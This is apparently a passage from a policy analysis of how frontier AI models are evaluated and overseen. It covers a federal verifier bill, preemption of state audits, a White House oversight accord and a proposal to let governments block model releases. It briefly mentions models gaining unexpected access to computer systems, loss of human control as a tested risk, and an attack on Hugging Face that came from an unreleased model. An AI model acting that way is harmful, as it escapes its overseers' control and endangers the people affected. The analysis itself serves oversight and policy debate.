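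Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few organisations might take on the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. The immunity also means that a merely careless verifier would have more to fear from losing its licence than from victims' lawsuits.

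Another possible weakness is the standard verifiers would apply. The bill counts risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could agree on the chance of a disaster but disagree on whether the mitigation is acceptable, because one expects the model to cure more diseases.

### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in September. On November 19, Trahan published a new outline but no new text. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

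As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind it targets. A federal law meant to strengthen outside evaluation could therefore replace the first state audits with federal ones before the state audits begin. Trahan's outline would instead let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

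*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports arguments for and against letting federal law override state AI rules. Matt Schruers, head of a technology industry association, wants one consistent standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes a broad ban on state rules and said of a proposed three-year ban, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He does want the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

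Schruers's concern about small businesses applies more to state AI rules in general than to these audits, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI development can afford an auditor. The more realistic concern is that several states could ask for slightly different audits of the same company, which would duplicate work.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI, but that the form of any legislation is still unclear and states may move faster than Congress. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

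### What the White House accord has produced

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026 asks for much of what a law might require, but without a regulator. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each promised four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they gain unexpected access to computer systems.
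2. An internal team checks that the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsider, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The fourth layer could give evaluators some influence. A board committee can question the chief executive about a fault that an engineering manager has put off. But the committee belongs to the company, and the accord doesn't cover what happens if the committee decides to do nothing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could both keep their promise even if one's evaluations are much more thorough than the other's.

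For two months, the accord had no deadlines for these steps. Officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review their compliance.

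OpenAI and Anthropic, which already work with outside evaluators, can easily meet these deadlines. The December deadline would matter more at a company without a comparable evaluator, because it could lead the company to appoint its first. The milestones so far concern appointments and meetings, and none requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or fix a fault by a certain date.

A voluntary promise can acquire some legal force once a company repeats it to the public. If a company that signed the accord told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, American consumer protection law could treat this as deception. The accord could also lead to binding rules. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord's text allows for the possibility that laws or regulations will later include the same measures.

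### The proposal to let governments block a release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more than either the accord or the FRONTIER Act would provide. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that the government should treat advanced AI models like aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before anyone may sell them. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain amount of computing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

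The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Either way, they would supply the evidence and the government would decide, so a developer could no longer overrule the finding. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer could release a new model between two assessments.

Amodei had earlier favoured only transparency. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much advanced models could affect cybersecurity. His proposal is more credible because the rules would apply to his own company, though an established developer can also afford compulsory testing more easily than a new competitor.

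The tests may not be good enough for regulators, customers or investors to rely on so heavily. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable when evaluators test several agents acting together instead of single models.

Suppose 10 of 100 new models are too dangerous to release. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones would block eight dangerous models and nine safe ones. It would also give the other two dangerous models official approval. Blocking nine safe models for a few months might be reasonable if a dangerous one could kill thousands of people, but much harder to justify if the worst likely outcome were a wave of fraud.

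Governments can also abuse a power to block models. An administration could delay models from a company that criticised it and quickly approve those from a donor. Amodei acknowledges this danger and would limit the power to the four named risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The FRONTIER Act's hearings, time limits and court review show what such protections might look like. They would help less if a company chose to quietly please the government rather than spend months on an appeal, even one it would win.

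Blocking power might also make developers less frank. OpenAI had little to lose by helping CAISI understand ChatGPT Agent, and that help led to a repair within a day. If CAISI's report could have kept the product off the market, OpenAI's lawyers might have wanted to approve every answer. A law can require access to records but is much less effective at getting engineers to volunteer their doubts.

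Control over releases would not cover everything either. The Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The blocking power Amodei describes applies to deployment, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover development and internal use. Lieu and Moran's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but it excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test, and an evaluator's alarming test result would not count as an incident.

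### Making evaluation compulsory without a veto

A legislature could also require outside evaluation but leave the release decision to the developer. This would address the weakness evaluators complain about most. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

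OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but ended up with only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If the law had required at least 20 days, SecureBio would not have had to choose between a hurried test and no test, and OpenAI would not have had to worry that a competitor was gaining time by allowing less.

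The law could forbid a model's release until the evaluator has finished and the developer has published an answer to each recommendation. This would delay some launches by a few weeks, but a mistaken evaluator could not keep a safe model off the market. Customers and insurers would have the findings before they agreed to buy or insure the model, and investors could compare the findings with what the company had told them.

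A developer willing to endure the criticism could still release a dangerous model. This is a serious problem if the model might help someone start a pandemic, because many of the people at risk will never buy the product or own the company's shares. It matters much less for faults like the banking agent's, where customers bear most of the harm and can refuse to buy. Lawmakers could therefore require evaluation of all advanced models and a published response from their developers, and reserve the power to block releases for a few dangers where customers or courts would react too late.
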